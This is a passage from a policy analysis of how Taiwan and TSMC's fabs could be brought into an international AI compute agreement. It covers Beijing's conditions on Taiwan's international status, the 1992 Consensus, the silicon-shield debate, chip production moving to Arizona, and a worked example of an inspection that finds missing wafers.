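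A stronger arrangement would add other guarantors. The inspectorate could sign alongside Washington and Taipei, as the IAEA did, and the governments that supply TSMC could make parallel agreements through their own offices in Taiwan. Many already have investment agreements with Taiwan, which Hsieh notes often say "authorities" instead of "state" and "arrangement" instead of "treaty". Beijing's reaction would be harder to manage. It accepted Taiwan's trade agreements with Singapore and New Zealand when Ma Ying-jeou was president, but Hsieh does not expect it to tolerate any new agreement with Taiwan under President Lai.

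## Beijing's conditions for Taiwan's presence and its likely objections

Beijing has no say in agreements between AIT and TECRO, but it would have a say in any compute agreement it joined. It has published its terms for Taiwan's presence in international bodies several times since 1993. Most of them concern Taiwan's name, its status and Beijing's consent, with very few covering what Taiwan may do after it joins.

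### The white papers of 1993, 2000 and 2022

China's Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office set out the basic terms in *The Taiwan Question and Reunification of China* (1993), the first of three white papers on Taiwan. They argued that a state's sovereignty is indivisible, so the PRC's government must represent all of China in international organisations. Under these terms, Taiwan could not return to the UN or its specialised agencies, and "in principle" could not join other intergovernmental bodies. Beijing would consider exceptions only on the premise of one China and "in a manner agreeable and acceptable to the Chinese Government".

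Two exceptions already existed, APEC and the Asian Development Bank, and the white paper's account of them contains most of Beijing's conditions. Taiwan's participation depended on an agreement between the Chinese government and "the parties concerned". The PRC was a full member as a sovereign state, and Taiwan could take part only as "a region of China", under the name "Taipei, China" in the bank and "Chinese Taipei" in APEC. The white paper calls this "only an ad hoc arrangement" that could not serve as a "model" for other organisations.

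The passage is better evidence of what Beijing wanted than of what it obtained. According to the passage, the agreements "explicitly prescribe" these terms, but Taipei maintains that the APEC memorandum it signed does not mention one China. In May 2026, Taiwan's foreign ministry again rejected the one-China principle as the basis for Taiwan's seat and called Taiwan a full member, according to Focus Taiwan's *Gov't says Taiwan a full APEC member, blasts TAO's 'one-China' remark*.

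"The parties concerned" are the organisation and its members, so Beijing can settle Taiwan's terms without negotiating with Taipei. Reuters reports that Beijing refuses to talk to President Lai, whom it calls a "separatist". A third government would probably have to carry proposals between Beijing and Taipei, as South Korea did for APEC in 1991.

The same two offices published the second white paper, *The One-China Principle and the Taiwan Issue*, in February 2000. It is slightly more flexible than the first, barring Taiwan from organisations "whose membership is confined to sovereign states" but acknowledging that Beijing has made arrangements for some that "accept regional membership". Under its terms, Taiwan may join the WTO only after the PRC, as the GATT Council's chairman had stated in 1992. The Chinese text gives Taiwan's name in all three bodies as 中国台北 ("Taipei of China"), Beijing's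 preferred form. Like the first paper, the second rules out using these arrangements as a model.

A clause admitting territories as well as states could make it easier to include Taiwan in a compute agreement. Beijing has compromised on Taiwan's membership in organisations with such clauses, but has always refused it in those open only to states.

The third white paper dates from August 2022, and the full text is in the Chinese Consulate General in Penang's *Development of China*. It says that after unification, with the central government's approval, international agencies could open offices in Taiwan and "relevant international conventions can be applied" there. A chip inspectorate could presumably have a Taiwan office on those terms. Taipei would see this as a warning, because every such office and treaty would depend on Beijing's permission.

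These conditions partly apply to private business too. The 1993 white paper treats flights to Taiwan as a political matter, on the ground that airspace is part of a country's territory. Under the paper's rules, state-run airlines from countries with diplomatic ties to Beijing may not fly there. Privately run airlines from those countries may, but only after their government has consulted Beijing. By then, Beijing had consented to flights by airlines from Britain, Germany and Canada. Beijing could apply the same reasoning to inspectors in Taiwan, even if a private company employed them and TSMC had invited them.

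### How the conditions compare with practice

Beijing repeated largely the same principles in 2026. In May, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said Taiwan needed the central government's approval to attend the World Health Assembly. In September, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that Taiwan "has never been a country and will never be a country", according to Global Times.

Beijing applies the one-China principle even to bodies it does not belong to. Taiwan was due to attend the Pacific Islands Forum leaders' meeting from 30 August 2026 in Palau, one of Taiwan's diplomatic partners. Solomon Islands had kept Taiwan out of the previous year's meeting after Chinese protests. Asked about Palau, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun urged the forum's secretariat to abide by the principle and avoid "disrupting" its relations with China (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's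 Remarks on August 11, 2026*, 2026).

Beijing's limits on the rank of Taiwan's representatives have a weaker basis in its documents. The 1993 paper sets no rule about rank in its passage on international organisations. The limits come from Beijing's reading of the APEC memorandum and from the "established practices" it now cites. Beijing also enforces them unevenly. Vincent Chao, deputy secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council, accompanied Taiwan's envoy to the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Two months earlier, Beijing had refused to admit Taiwan's economics minister to an APEC meeting.

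The order of entry has varied even more. Taiwan was a founding member of the Asian Development Bank in 1966, twenty years before the PRC joined. Taiwan kept its membership, but the bank renamed it "Taipei, China" over its protests.

| Beijing's condition | Where it held | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A name that links Taiwan to China | APEC, the Asian Development Bank, the Pacific tuna commission and the World Health Assembly | The WTO's full name for Taiwan omits China; the southern bluefin commission, without the PRC, says "Fishing Entity of Taiwan" |
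| No status as a state | All the bodies in this table | None, though WTO members refused to add "of China" in 2000 |
| Beijing's prior agreement | APEC, the WTO, the World Health Assembly and ICAO | The Pacific tuna convention passed while the PRC abstained; IAEA inspections continued after 1971 without its express consent |
| The PRC enters first | The WTO, by three weeks | APEC admitted both on one day; Taiwan preceded the PRC in the Asian Development Bank and under IAEA safeguards |
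| Limits on rank | No president at APEC; no chair of the Pacific tuna commission | Former vice presidents and a senior security official at APEC |
| No precedent for other bodies | Disclaimers in the 1993 and 2000 papers; a similar clause in the Pacific tuna convention | "Chinese Taipei" spread from sport to trade, fishing and health; a North Pacific commission copied the fishing-entity terms |

Beijing's condition that Taiwan not be treated as a state is the only one in the table without an exception, so negotiators should expect Beijing to hold to it. In most of the cases where another condition was not met, Beijing was outside the body, lacked the votes to stop Taiwan or needed other members' approval for its own entry. In compute negotiations, the other governments would need Beijing's signature, so the table probably makes Beijing look more flexible than it would be there.

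### The 1992 Consensus

Beijing approved Taiwan's attendance at the World Health Assembly when Taiwan had a president who accepted the "1992 Consensus". The consensus is a disputed understanding between two nominally private bodies that negotiate for their governments, Taiwan's Straits Exchange Foundation and the PRC's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits.

The Taiwanese foundation and the PRC's association met in Hong Kong in late October 1992 and failed to agree on how to express "one China". In President Ma Ying-jeou's account, published by Taiwan's Presidential Office as *President Ma addresses Mainland Affairs Council* (2015), the foundation suggested on 3 November that each side state its interpretation orally, and the association replied on 16 November that it respected and accepted the suggestion. Neither side signed a joint text. The Taiwanese minister Su Chi first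 called the exchange the "1992 Consensus" in April 2000.

Ma's party, the KMT, understands the 1992 consensus as "one China, respective interpretations", meaning that both sides accept that there is one China, which for the KMT is the ROC. Koo Chen-fu, who chaired the Taiwanese foundation in 1992, also took the consensus to allow separate interpretations. The Taipei Times reported that in April 2000 he called a return to it "the only way to break the current stalemate".

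Beijing's version leaves much less room for disagreement. According to the 2000 white paper, the two bodies agreed that each would say that "both sides of the Taiwan Straits adhere to the One-China Principle". The 2022 paper describes the consensus as one that "embodies the one-China principle", which for Beijing means that the PRC is China's only legal government.

Both readings have some support in the correspondence. The encyclopedia article *1992 Consensus* quotes the letter of 16 November, in which the PRC's association wrote that both sides upheld one China and sought unification, but that talks on "functional issues" would not touch on the political meaning of one China. The letter supports Beijing on the principle, but it also suggests that the two sides agreed mainly to set that meaning aside while they dealt with practical business such as authenticating documents.

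Beijing has sometimes accepted ambiguity about the meaning of "one China" at the highest level. Ma recounted that in March 2008 China's leader, Hu Jintao, told President George W. Bush by telephone that the two sides recognised one China but agreed to differ on its definition. *The CCP Commemorates the 30th Anniversary of the 1992 Consensus* (Dotson, 2022) argues that the Communist Party has since tried to change what the 1992 Consensus means.

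Taiwan's present government rejects the consensus, as Tsai Ing-wen's did. The main reason is that even the KMT's version starts from one China, while Lai describes Taiwan as a sovereign, independent nation. Beijing also links the consensus to unification. In the 2022 paper, it offers talks based on the consensus as part of a plan to make Taiwan a special administrative region, like Hong Kong. Lai has instead offered dialogue under a principle of "equal dignity", according to a January 2026 translation by Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University.

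Ma replied that the consensus had worked, crediting it with 21 cross-strait agreements and Taiwan's attendance at the World Health Assembly and ICAO. He also warned that past gains disappear when one side disregards it. His record supports the claim that accepting Beijing's terms brings access, though both bodies stopped inviting Taiwan after he left office.

The dispute has closed the channel through which the two sides could have negotiated Taiwan's part in a compute agreement. Taiwan Security Monitor reports that in January 2026 the Taiwan Affairs Office repeated that the two bodies could resume their dialogue only if Taipei recognised the 1992 consensus. A KMT victory in the presidential election due in January 2028 might reopen the channel. The functional formula of 1992 would suit a subject as technical as counting chips, but an arrangement that relied on the consensus could lapse after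 the following election.

### Likely objections to a compute agreement

Beijing's objections to a compute agreement must be inferred, because no such agreement is under negotiation. Its published conditions and past conduct suggest at least four.

Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign alongside Taiwan if both appeared as states. The 1993 paper rejects "one country, two seats" in bodies for sovereign states, and two signatures on the same page would closely resemble that. A separate document signed as "Chinese Taipei" would be easier to accept, since the PRC belongs to a tuna commission that Taiwan joined in this way. Beijing might still ask for a lower-ranking signatory, such as an industry association or TSMC. It used industry associations in the steel dispute of 2002, but neither an association nor TSMC could commit Taiwan's government.

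Beijing would object to an American guarantee of Taiwan's compliance on different grounds, because it maintains that Washington may have only unofficial relations with Taiwan. In May 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called honouring past American commitments on Taiwan an "international obligation" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2026*, 2026). Beijing has objected even to American advice. Taiwan Security Monitor reports that when AIT's director in Taipei, Raymond Greene, urged Beijing to keep talking to Taiwan's elected government, the Taiwan Affairs Office replied that Taiwan was an internal affair in which outsiders must not interfere.

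Beijing would also suspect Washington's motives over chips. In January the Taiwan Affairs Office complained that TSMC's growing investment in the United States would destroy "the roots of industry on the island". Beijing could easily describe an American guarantor as another step towards American control of the company. Yet it has tolerated the AIT–TECRO nuclear agreement, which helps keep nuclear weapons out of Taiwan. It might also tolerate an American promise limited to machines and software, particularly if the text did not mention Taiwan's defence.

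Beijing would probably argue longest over direct dealings between the inspectorate and Taipei. At the WHO, it approves Taiwanese experts one by one. A similar requirement would make inspections unworkable, because the MIRI draft gives a government only 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site. The IAEA would be a better precedent. It calls its relations with Taiwan's regulator "non-governmental", a label that satisfies Beijing, and does not need Beijing's permission for each visit.

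The nationality of the inspectors could be harder to settle. Taipei would want to keep PRC officials out of TSMC's plants, where they might learn manufacturing secrets or details useful in an attack. Beijing could object that it was a leading party denied access that others had, and that it was being barred from what it considers its own territory. The agreement could adopt a rule like the one in the IAEA's standard safeguards agreements, which lets a government refuse particular inspectors. The text would then not single out the PRC, but Beijing would notice if Taipei refused only Chinese nationals. Barring both American and Chinese inspectors from Taiwan's fabs would be easier to defend, although the two governments would then have to trust inspectors from other countries.

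### What Beijing could gain from counting chips

Beijing also has reasons to want inspectors in Taiwan. American companies design most of the AI chips that TSMC makes, so with a verified count of TSMC's production, Beijing would know much more about how much computing power its main rival, the United States, was acquiring. It now relies on company accounts, trade data and its own intelligence. If the agreement capped production, Taiwan's fabs would be one of the best places to check whether the United States was keeping to the cap.

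Beijing has also declared an interest in limiting the dangers of AI. AsiaOne reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for coordination on AI safety. His appeal, as reported, did not mention chips, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on them. But it does suggest Beijing would find it awkward to reject a serious agreement only because of Taiwan's title.

A count of the chips leaving Taiwan would be less valuable to Beijing for several reasons. Beijing would have to open its own fabs and data centres to inspection in return. It might also doubt that the count covered the whole American supply, because TSMC and others also make chips in the United States. And if the agreement left American export controls in place, Beijing would have an accurate count of the chips but still be unable to buy them. It would be more likely to compromise on Taiwan's participation if the agreement also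 limited the American lead in AI or relaxed those controls.

If so, Beijing would hold some objections more firmly than others. It would probably reject an agreement that Taiwan signed as a state, but bargain over an inspectorate's contacts with Taipei. Its position on American guarantees and Chinese inspectors would depend on how much information it received by other means. The MIRI draft would give Beijing unfiltered production data, which might make up for having no Chinese inspectors in the fabs, though Taipei would have strong reasons to refuse both.

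### Accepting the treaty on Taiwan's behalf

Beijing could try to avoid these negotiations by joining the compute agreement for all of China and declaring that this includes Taiwan. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally binds a party across its entire territory, so Beijing could argue that it doesn't need a special clause to cover Taiwan.

Beijing has long claimed the sole right to make treaties for China. In 1972 it told the UN that every signature, ratification or accession by Chiang Kai-shek's government since 1 October 1949 was void, and that it would examine the treaties before deciding whether to join them. It has repeated the point for particular treaties, including the convention on racial discrimination. When it signed and later ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, it declared Taipei's 1967 signature "illegal and null and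 void", according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

In Beijing's view, such a declaration cancels Taipei's consent, but it does not put the treaty into effect in Taiwan. Taiwan's courts and officials apply that covenant and its companion on civil and political rights because Taiwan's legislature wrote both into domestic law in 2009.

The International Health Regulations are the closest example of Beijing accepting obligations for Taiwan. When they took effect in 2007, Beijing declared that they applied to its whole territory, including Taiwan. Verdragenbank's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Beijing named its own health ministry as the national contact point. The entry lists Hong Kong and Macau as covered by China's participation, but lists Taiwan separately.

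In practice, the WHO deals directly with Taiwan's disease-control agency. Beijing cites that channel as proof that Taiwan is not cut off from health information, and in doing so concedes that its own ministry cannot report for Taiwan's hospitals.

A compute agreement would expose the same problem much sooner, because Beijing cannot obtain records from Taiwan's companies, admit inspectors to the island or stop a production line there. If Beijing accepted the MIRI draft on Taiwan's behalf, it would probably miss the 120-day deadline for registering the island's large AI clusters, and other parties could accuse it of breaking promises it could not keep.

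Beijing's acceptance could even reduce inspectors' access to Taiwan. Taipei might admit inspectors under its own agreement with the agency, but it would have good reason to turn them away if they came on Beijing's authority, because admitting them would look like accepting Beijing's rule. Beijing could then cite the refusal to justify searching ships bound for Taiwan or taking stronger measures. Governments that had accepted Beijing's declaration would have helped create that pretext.

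They could refuse to do so by recording, when Beijing joined, that its consent created no obligations for territory it did not control. Beijing would object to that statement, but a milder one might be enough. It would state that the agreement leaves every government's position on sovereignty unchanged and that whoever controls a fab must carry out the inspection duties there.

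## The silicon shield and Taiwan's interest in joining

Even if Beijing signed an agreement, inspectors could not enter TSMC's fabs without Taipei's consent. Before consenting, Taiwan's government would have to consider the "silicon shield", the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters an attack or makes outside help more likely. If the claim is right, an agreement to make fewer AI chips could make Taiwan less safe, although some terms might make it safer.

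### Two arguments under one name

The term "silicon shield" comes from Craig Addison, a journalist who used it in a September 2000 newspaper essay and in a book the following year. The essay, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000), covers computers and networking equipment as much as chips. Addison argued that an attack on Taiwan would cut off supplies to companies such as IBM and Dell and wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares. He concluded that the United States would very probably step in, much as it had fought Iraq partly to protect Kuwait's oil.

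Over the next decade, Taiwanese companies moved much of their laptop and phone production to China. Addison (2022) recalls in *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield* that his 2009 documentary therefore argued instead that China would hold back because an attack would damage its own economy. According to the Taipei Times, Andy Grove of Intel called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

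Beijing's potential losses depend on what China buys from Taiwan, while the incentive for the United States and its allies to help Taiwan depends on what they buy. American export controls can therefore reduce Beijing's losses without making Taiwan less important to Washington.

### What Beijing would lose, and what it might hope to win

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that the company's importance to the Chinese economy was a deterrent, according to the Taipei Times. The deterrent has probably weakened since then. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) argues that each peacetime export control reduces the shock China would suffer if it lost Taiwan's chips in a war. The controls also push China to find substitutes. Chinese engineers don't have the EUV lithography machines that Taiwan has, but they have already used an older kind to make more advanced chips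 than many outsiders expected.

If those efforts fail, the fabs might become a reason to attack. A Taiwanese chip executive in Addison's film compared the industry to jade in the pocket of someone who cannot defend himself. McKinney cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, who called in 2022 for seizing TSMC to secure China's industry. The remark shows that the idea has supporters in Beijing, but it does not establish what the leadership thinks.

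In 2021, McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan make an invasion less tempting by threatening to destroy its own chipmaking machines if China attacked. Critics answered that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. This is true, but deterrence only requires that losing the chips would make an invasion less attractive, whatever Beijing's original motive. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would cause enormous damage anyway.

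Other critics thought the threat unnecessary because the fabs could not run for long without parts from ASML. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could also disable its EUV machines remotely. McKinney, who has an interest in seeing his proposal vindicated, regards remote shutdown as a cleaner version of the same threat, but he concedes that the command might not get through if China first cut Taiwan's undersea cables.

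### Whether dependence would bring help

The potential losses outside China are large. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's output in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. That figure covers the whole war, so it is not comparable with Flournoy's estimate for the loss of TSMC. The US military also relies on TSMC, whose chips go into equipment including F-35 fighter aircraft.

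These figures are good evidence that other countries want to avoid a war, but weaker evidence that they would fight in one. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth because the United States has wanted to keep the Communist Party from taking Taiwan since 1945, decades before the island became a leading chipmaker. That history shows Washington had other reasons to care about Taiwan, but chips could still have given it another. Another writer in the Taipei Times argues instead that Taiwan shields TSMC, since the company could not survive in its present form after a Chinese takeover.

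Governments that depend on Taiwan can also respond by building fabs elsewhere. In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, Roger Liu, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, therefore treats the shield as a changing mixture of leverage and vulnerability that Taiwan cannot rely on as insurance. This seems the most defensible view. Taiwan's chips probably make a war more damaging for everyone, but nobody can say how much they reduce the chance of one.

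### How much production has moved abroad

Washington has pressed Taiwan to move some of its chipmaking to the United States. Under a deal reached in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI production. Taipei is to guarantee up to another $250 billion in credit, for which it expects to set aside $6.25 billion to $10 billion, according to the Taipei Times. The investment memorandum still has to go to Taiwan's legislature.

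The deal ties tariff relief to building fabs in the United States. According to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*, a company building an American fab may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity from Taiwan tariff-free. Once the fab is running, the allowance falls to 1.5 times what the fab makes. A company with 40% of its capacity in the United States could ship the output of the other 60% tariff-free, because 60 is 1.5 times 40. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened 100% tariffs on chipmakers that did not build in the United States.

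TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. The company added the last $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the planned total to 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). These sums probably overlap with the January commitment, which Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said drew on companies' existing plans. At a groundbreaking ceremony on 4 December, Trump said the total had risen to $365 billion. TSMC then told Taiwan's Central News Agency that it was still $265 billion, as 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026) reports.

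TSMC has built much less in Arizona than it has promised. In May only one of the six Arizona fabs then planned was operating, and about 90% of the most advanced logic chips still came from Taiwan, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* notes that the July expansion has no timetable and will depend on demand.

Official targets are hard to compare because they measure different things:

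- Lutnick says that American fabs made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used when Trump took office, and that the share is heading for 40% and then 50% (The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026)).
- The Trump administration has also spoken of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taipei calls impossible.
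- TSMC expects to have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips in the United States by the early 2030s.

Taiwan is also expanding its chip production. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said TSMC has 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants under construction or planned on the island, and that the United States could never build that many (中央社's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026)). Taiwan could therefore lose market share while making more chips.

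### The unwritten rule about new technology

Taipei says it keeps the newest processes at home through the "N-2" principle, which allows technology to go abroad only when it is two generations behind. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads the National Science and Technology Council, defended the rule in the legislature in December 2026. He said Taiwan was already mass-producing 2-nanometre chips and would start on 1.4-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, so it would be two generations ahead when TSMC's next Arizona fab began making 3-nanometre chips.

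Wu also admitted that the principle was unwritten. Premier Cho Jung-tai called it a tacit understanding between government and industry, according to 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026). Wu pointed to a government-appointed director on TSMC's board and the company's promise to keep its roots in Taiwan.

The understanding will be harder to uphold later, because TSMC also plans to use its 1.4-nanometre process, A14, in Arizona. By Wu's rule of thumb, each generation's figure is about 0.7 times the previous one, so Taiwan would have to be making chips at roughly 0.7 nanometres before A14 production in Arizona complied with N-2. If American customers wanted A14 chips from Arizona sooner, Taipei would have to choose between upholding N-2 and keeping good relations with Washington.

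Taiwan's parties disagree about how to manage this. The governing DPP describes the investments as an extension of Taiwan's industry abroad, and Cheng denies that the January deal will hollow it out. Liu Shu-pin, a legislator from the smaller opposition Taiwan People's Party, questioned Wu and Cho about N-2. Liu demanded a legal basis for it, a review across ministries and continuing supervision, and warned that companies might leave if Taiwan became unstable. In March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT accused the government of giving up TSMC in return for American protection.

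Taiwan's parties have been arguing about fabs abroad, so their views on a compute agreement have to be inferred. The DPP would probably want American guarantees and resist PRC inspectors. The KMT might be readier to negotiate with Beijing, since its chair met Xi in April 2026 and agreed with him on the 1992 Consensus, according to フォーカス台湾's *TSMCが米国に追加投資 政府「最大の生産能力や最先端技術は台湾に」* (2026). But it has also criticised the loss of production to Arizona, and could object to a cap on Taiwan's output on similar grounds. Liu's demand for a written law suggests that the Taiwan People's Party would not accept an informal promise about inspections.

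### Taipei's own use of chips as leverage

Taiwan has its own export controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to a list of organisations that Taiwanese exporters may supply only with a permit. American rules already stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so the listing mattered less for TSMC than for Taiwan's smaller suppliers. The listing also gave Taiwanese prosecutors a domestic rule to enforce.

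Taiwan more clearly tried to use chips in a diplomatic dispute with South Africa, whose government wanted Taiwan's representative office to leave the capital, Pretoria. In September 2025 Taipei announced that exporters would need permits to sell chips to South Africa, then suspended the measure within days, saying South Africa had asked for talks. The threat got a response, but South African buyers could have obtained most ordinary chips by other routes. Frequent threats of this kind would also damage Taiwan's reputation as a reliable supplier, which is part of the case for other countries to help it.

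*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the economics ministry was planning to align its export controls with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule so that Taiwan would not become a transit point for restricted AI chips and servers. But the closer Taiwan's rules are to Washington's, the harder it is for Taiwan to present itself to Beijing as an independent enforcer of a compute agreement.

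Taipei also uses the chip industry to win support abroad. At a trade show in September, it announced another $20 billion of investment in the United States and presented itself to the European Union as a democratic supplier (The Next Web's *Taiwan pledges $20bn more in US chip investment while courting the EU*). It can offer Europe more through access to its chips than through new factories.

### What an agreement could cost Taiwan

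A cap on AI chips would reduce TSMC's sales, and the effect on Taiwan would depend on where TSMC cut production. Suppose TSMC made 1,000 wafers of AI chips a month, 100 in Arizona and the rest in Taiwan, and a cap halved the total. If both places cut production by the same percentage, Taiwan would still make 450 wafers. If Washington insisted on full production in Arizona, Taiwan would make 400. But if Arizona made 400 of the original 1,000, Taiwan would make 300 under an equal percentage cut and only 100 if Arizona kept full production.

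The tariff deal could push TSMC in the same direction. For each wafer's worth of chips it makes in the United States, it can import 1.5 wafers' worth from Taiwan without tariffs, so it might prefer to cut production in Taiwan first. It could use some idle lines for phone and computer chips, probably at lower prices. Advanced packaging plants would be harder to fill because AI processors need them most.

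A complete halt would be worse, because TSMC would still have to pay for its machines and staff. If the halt also affected other chips, customers for those chips might switch to fabs in Arizona or to Samsung, and some would not come back. A halt in Taiwan alone would also give other governments a reason to build their own fabs faster, even if it began as a technical dispute over tracking.

The agreement could either weaken or strengthen the silicon shield. Governments that had agreed to accept fewer new AI chips would lose less if Taiwan's supply stopped, though they would still need its chips for phones, cars and weapons. If the agreement also let China buy more from TSMC, Beijing would again have more to lose from an attack. Looser export controls could therefore strengthen deterrence even if a cap reduced Taiwan's sales, but they would also give China more computing power.

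Inspections would put trade secrets at risk. To check for missing chips, inspectors would compare the wafers entering a production line with the working and defective chips leaving it. This would reveal the yield, from which competitors could infer a good deal about TSMC's costs. SMIC might learn how to make better chips from detailed process records, though not from a yield figure alone. If those records reached Beijing, China would need Taiwan less and TSMC would lose part of its lead.

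Taipei's greatest political fear would be a deal between Washington and Beijing made without it. Washington might agree to a cap that fell mainly on Taiwan, or offer Beijing Taiwanese production data in exchange for access to Chinese data centres. The Stimson Center finds that the American campaign to bring chipmaking home has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. Taipei could refuse to admit the inspectors, which would probably wreck the agreement, but refusing would be risky because Taiwan depends on American weapons and chipmaking tools.

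### Protection from being inspected

An agreement could also give other governments a new reason to keep Taiwan safe. If inspectors counted the world's AI chips at TSMC's plants, an attack would interrupt the count. Beijing would lose its best information about American chip supplies, and Washington could no longer be sure where new chips were going. The Lowy Institute suggests more broadly that coercion would become riskier if Taiwan were indispensable to AI governance as well as to chipmaking.

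This protection would be modest. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022 although it was under IAEA safeguards, and Russia still holds it despite the arrival of IAEA experts that September. Inspectors can report an attack and embarrass the attacker, but they cannot stop it, and their governments might withdraw them as tension rose. Beijing also values Taiwan itself more than a count of chips.

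An inspectorate might want to use the remote shut-off for EUV machines to enforce a halt, and the shut-off would also deny working fabs to an invader. But if the parties could order ASML to use it, Taiwan would have given outsiders the power to close its most important industry. Taipei would want to require its own approval except during an invasion, when its government might be unable to give it.

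### What Taipei could ask for

The easiest demands to justify concern the agreement's own work. Taipei could ask for:

- a secure supply of lithography machines, parts and memory for as long as its fabs pass inspection;
- equal percentage cuts in Taiwan and Arizona under any cap, with no change to its allocation without its consent;
- a time limit on halts caused by the inspectorate's delays, and compensation beyond that limit;
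- inspection reports that give numbers of chips and any discrepancies, but no process records.

Other governments could accept most of these terms without taking a position on Taiwan's status. Washington might resist equal cuts because it wants more production at home. Beijing might object to short reports because they would reveal less than it would receive under the MIRI draft, and it could reasonably want enough information to check the inspectors' conclusions. Independent experts could examine the detailed records inside the plant and certify the totals.

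Taipei could also ask the parties not to attack declared chip plants. India and Pakistan made a similar promise about nuclear facilities in 1988 and exchange lists of them every January, even though they have fought since. Beijing would reject any wording that gave up the use of force against Taiwan, but a rule covering inspected plants everywhere would also protect its own fabs. The MIRI draft permits strikes on AI hardware, so the drafters would have to narrow either that permission or the ban on attacking plants.

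Taipei would want Washington to promise to consult it before agreeing to anything that affected the fabs, and not to bargain over arms supplies to Taiwan. A president could break these promises, so approval by Congress would make them more reliable. Requiring Taiwan's own legislature to approve the inspections could also strengthen Taipei's negotiating position, because its negotiators could credibly say that legislators would reject a text without these protections.

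Taipei has more to gain from raising these demands early, while Taiwan still makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced chips. Each large fab that opens elsewhere makes Taiwan's consent less valuable.

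## Six ways to cover Taiwan's fabs, tested on one inspection

Suppose a compute agreement is in force and its inspection agency finds 3,000 wafers of AI chips unaccounted for at a TSMC fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. The fab's records show the wafers entering the production line but not leaving it as finished wafers or scrap. The agency's chances of finding out what happened depend on how the agreement covers Taiwan. The precedents suggest six designs. The comparison below assumes the rules of the MIRI draft except where a design replaces them.

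### What 3,000 wafers could become

The case assumes 60 large dies (the separate pieces of logic) on each wafer and a yield of 80%, so 3,000 wafers would give 144,000 working dies (3,000 × 60 × 0.8). If each became a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100, they would fill 9,000 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size that the draft leaves unmonitored. Some newer processors join two dies, which would halve the number of chips but not the total computing power.

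These assumptions are reasonable and slightly cautious. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* estimates that a standard wafer holds about 72 dies of a large Nvidia graphics processor, 47 of them flawless. It assumes Nvidia could sell about 55, because a die with a minor fault can still work. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) also puts 72 H100 dies on a wafer, but assumes twice the defect rate. At 55 saleable dies per wafer, the missing wafers would yield 165,000 chips. TSMC and its customers keep the real yields secret, so inspectors would have to learn a trade secret to reliably convert a wafer count into a chip count.

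According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run. All 144,000 chips working together at the same efficiency would need about two hours. The chips would be worth about $4.5 billion at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s.

An innocent explanation is more likely than theft. TSMC's largest sites process about 3,000 wafers a day or more, and a batch that staff had scrapped or moved without recording it correctly would look the same in the records as a stolen one. A thief would still have to cut and test the dies and package them with scarce high-bandwidth memory, which takes weeks. Inspectors would have some time, but they would want to see the scrap store and the records before anyone could alter them. Baker lists other measures for fabs, including instruments inside the production line and continuous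 monitoring of the gates. With both, the agency might already know whether the wafers were still in the building.

### Full membership in a new category

The agreement could admit separate customs territories, as the WTO does, or create a new class of chip-producing territory. Taiwan would then be a party, and Taipei would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.

The draft's council would first have to approve the search by consensus. Beijing would have little reason to block a search of a Taiwanese fab, but Washington might block one if the wafers belonged to an American company. Beijing's main opportunity to block this design would come earlier, when the negotiators decided whether to admit Taiwan.

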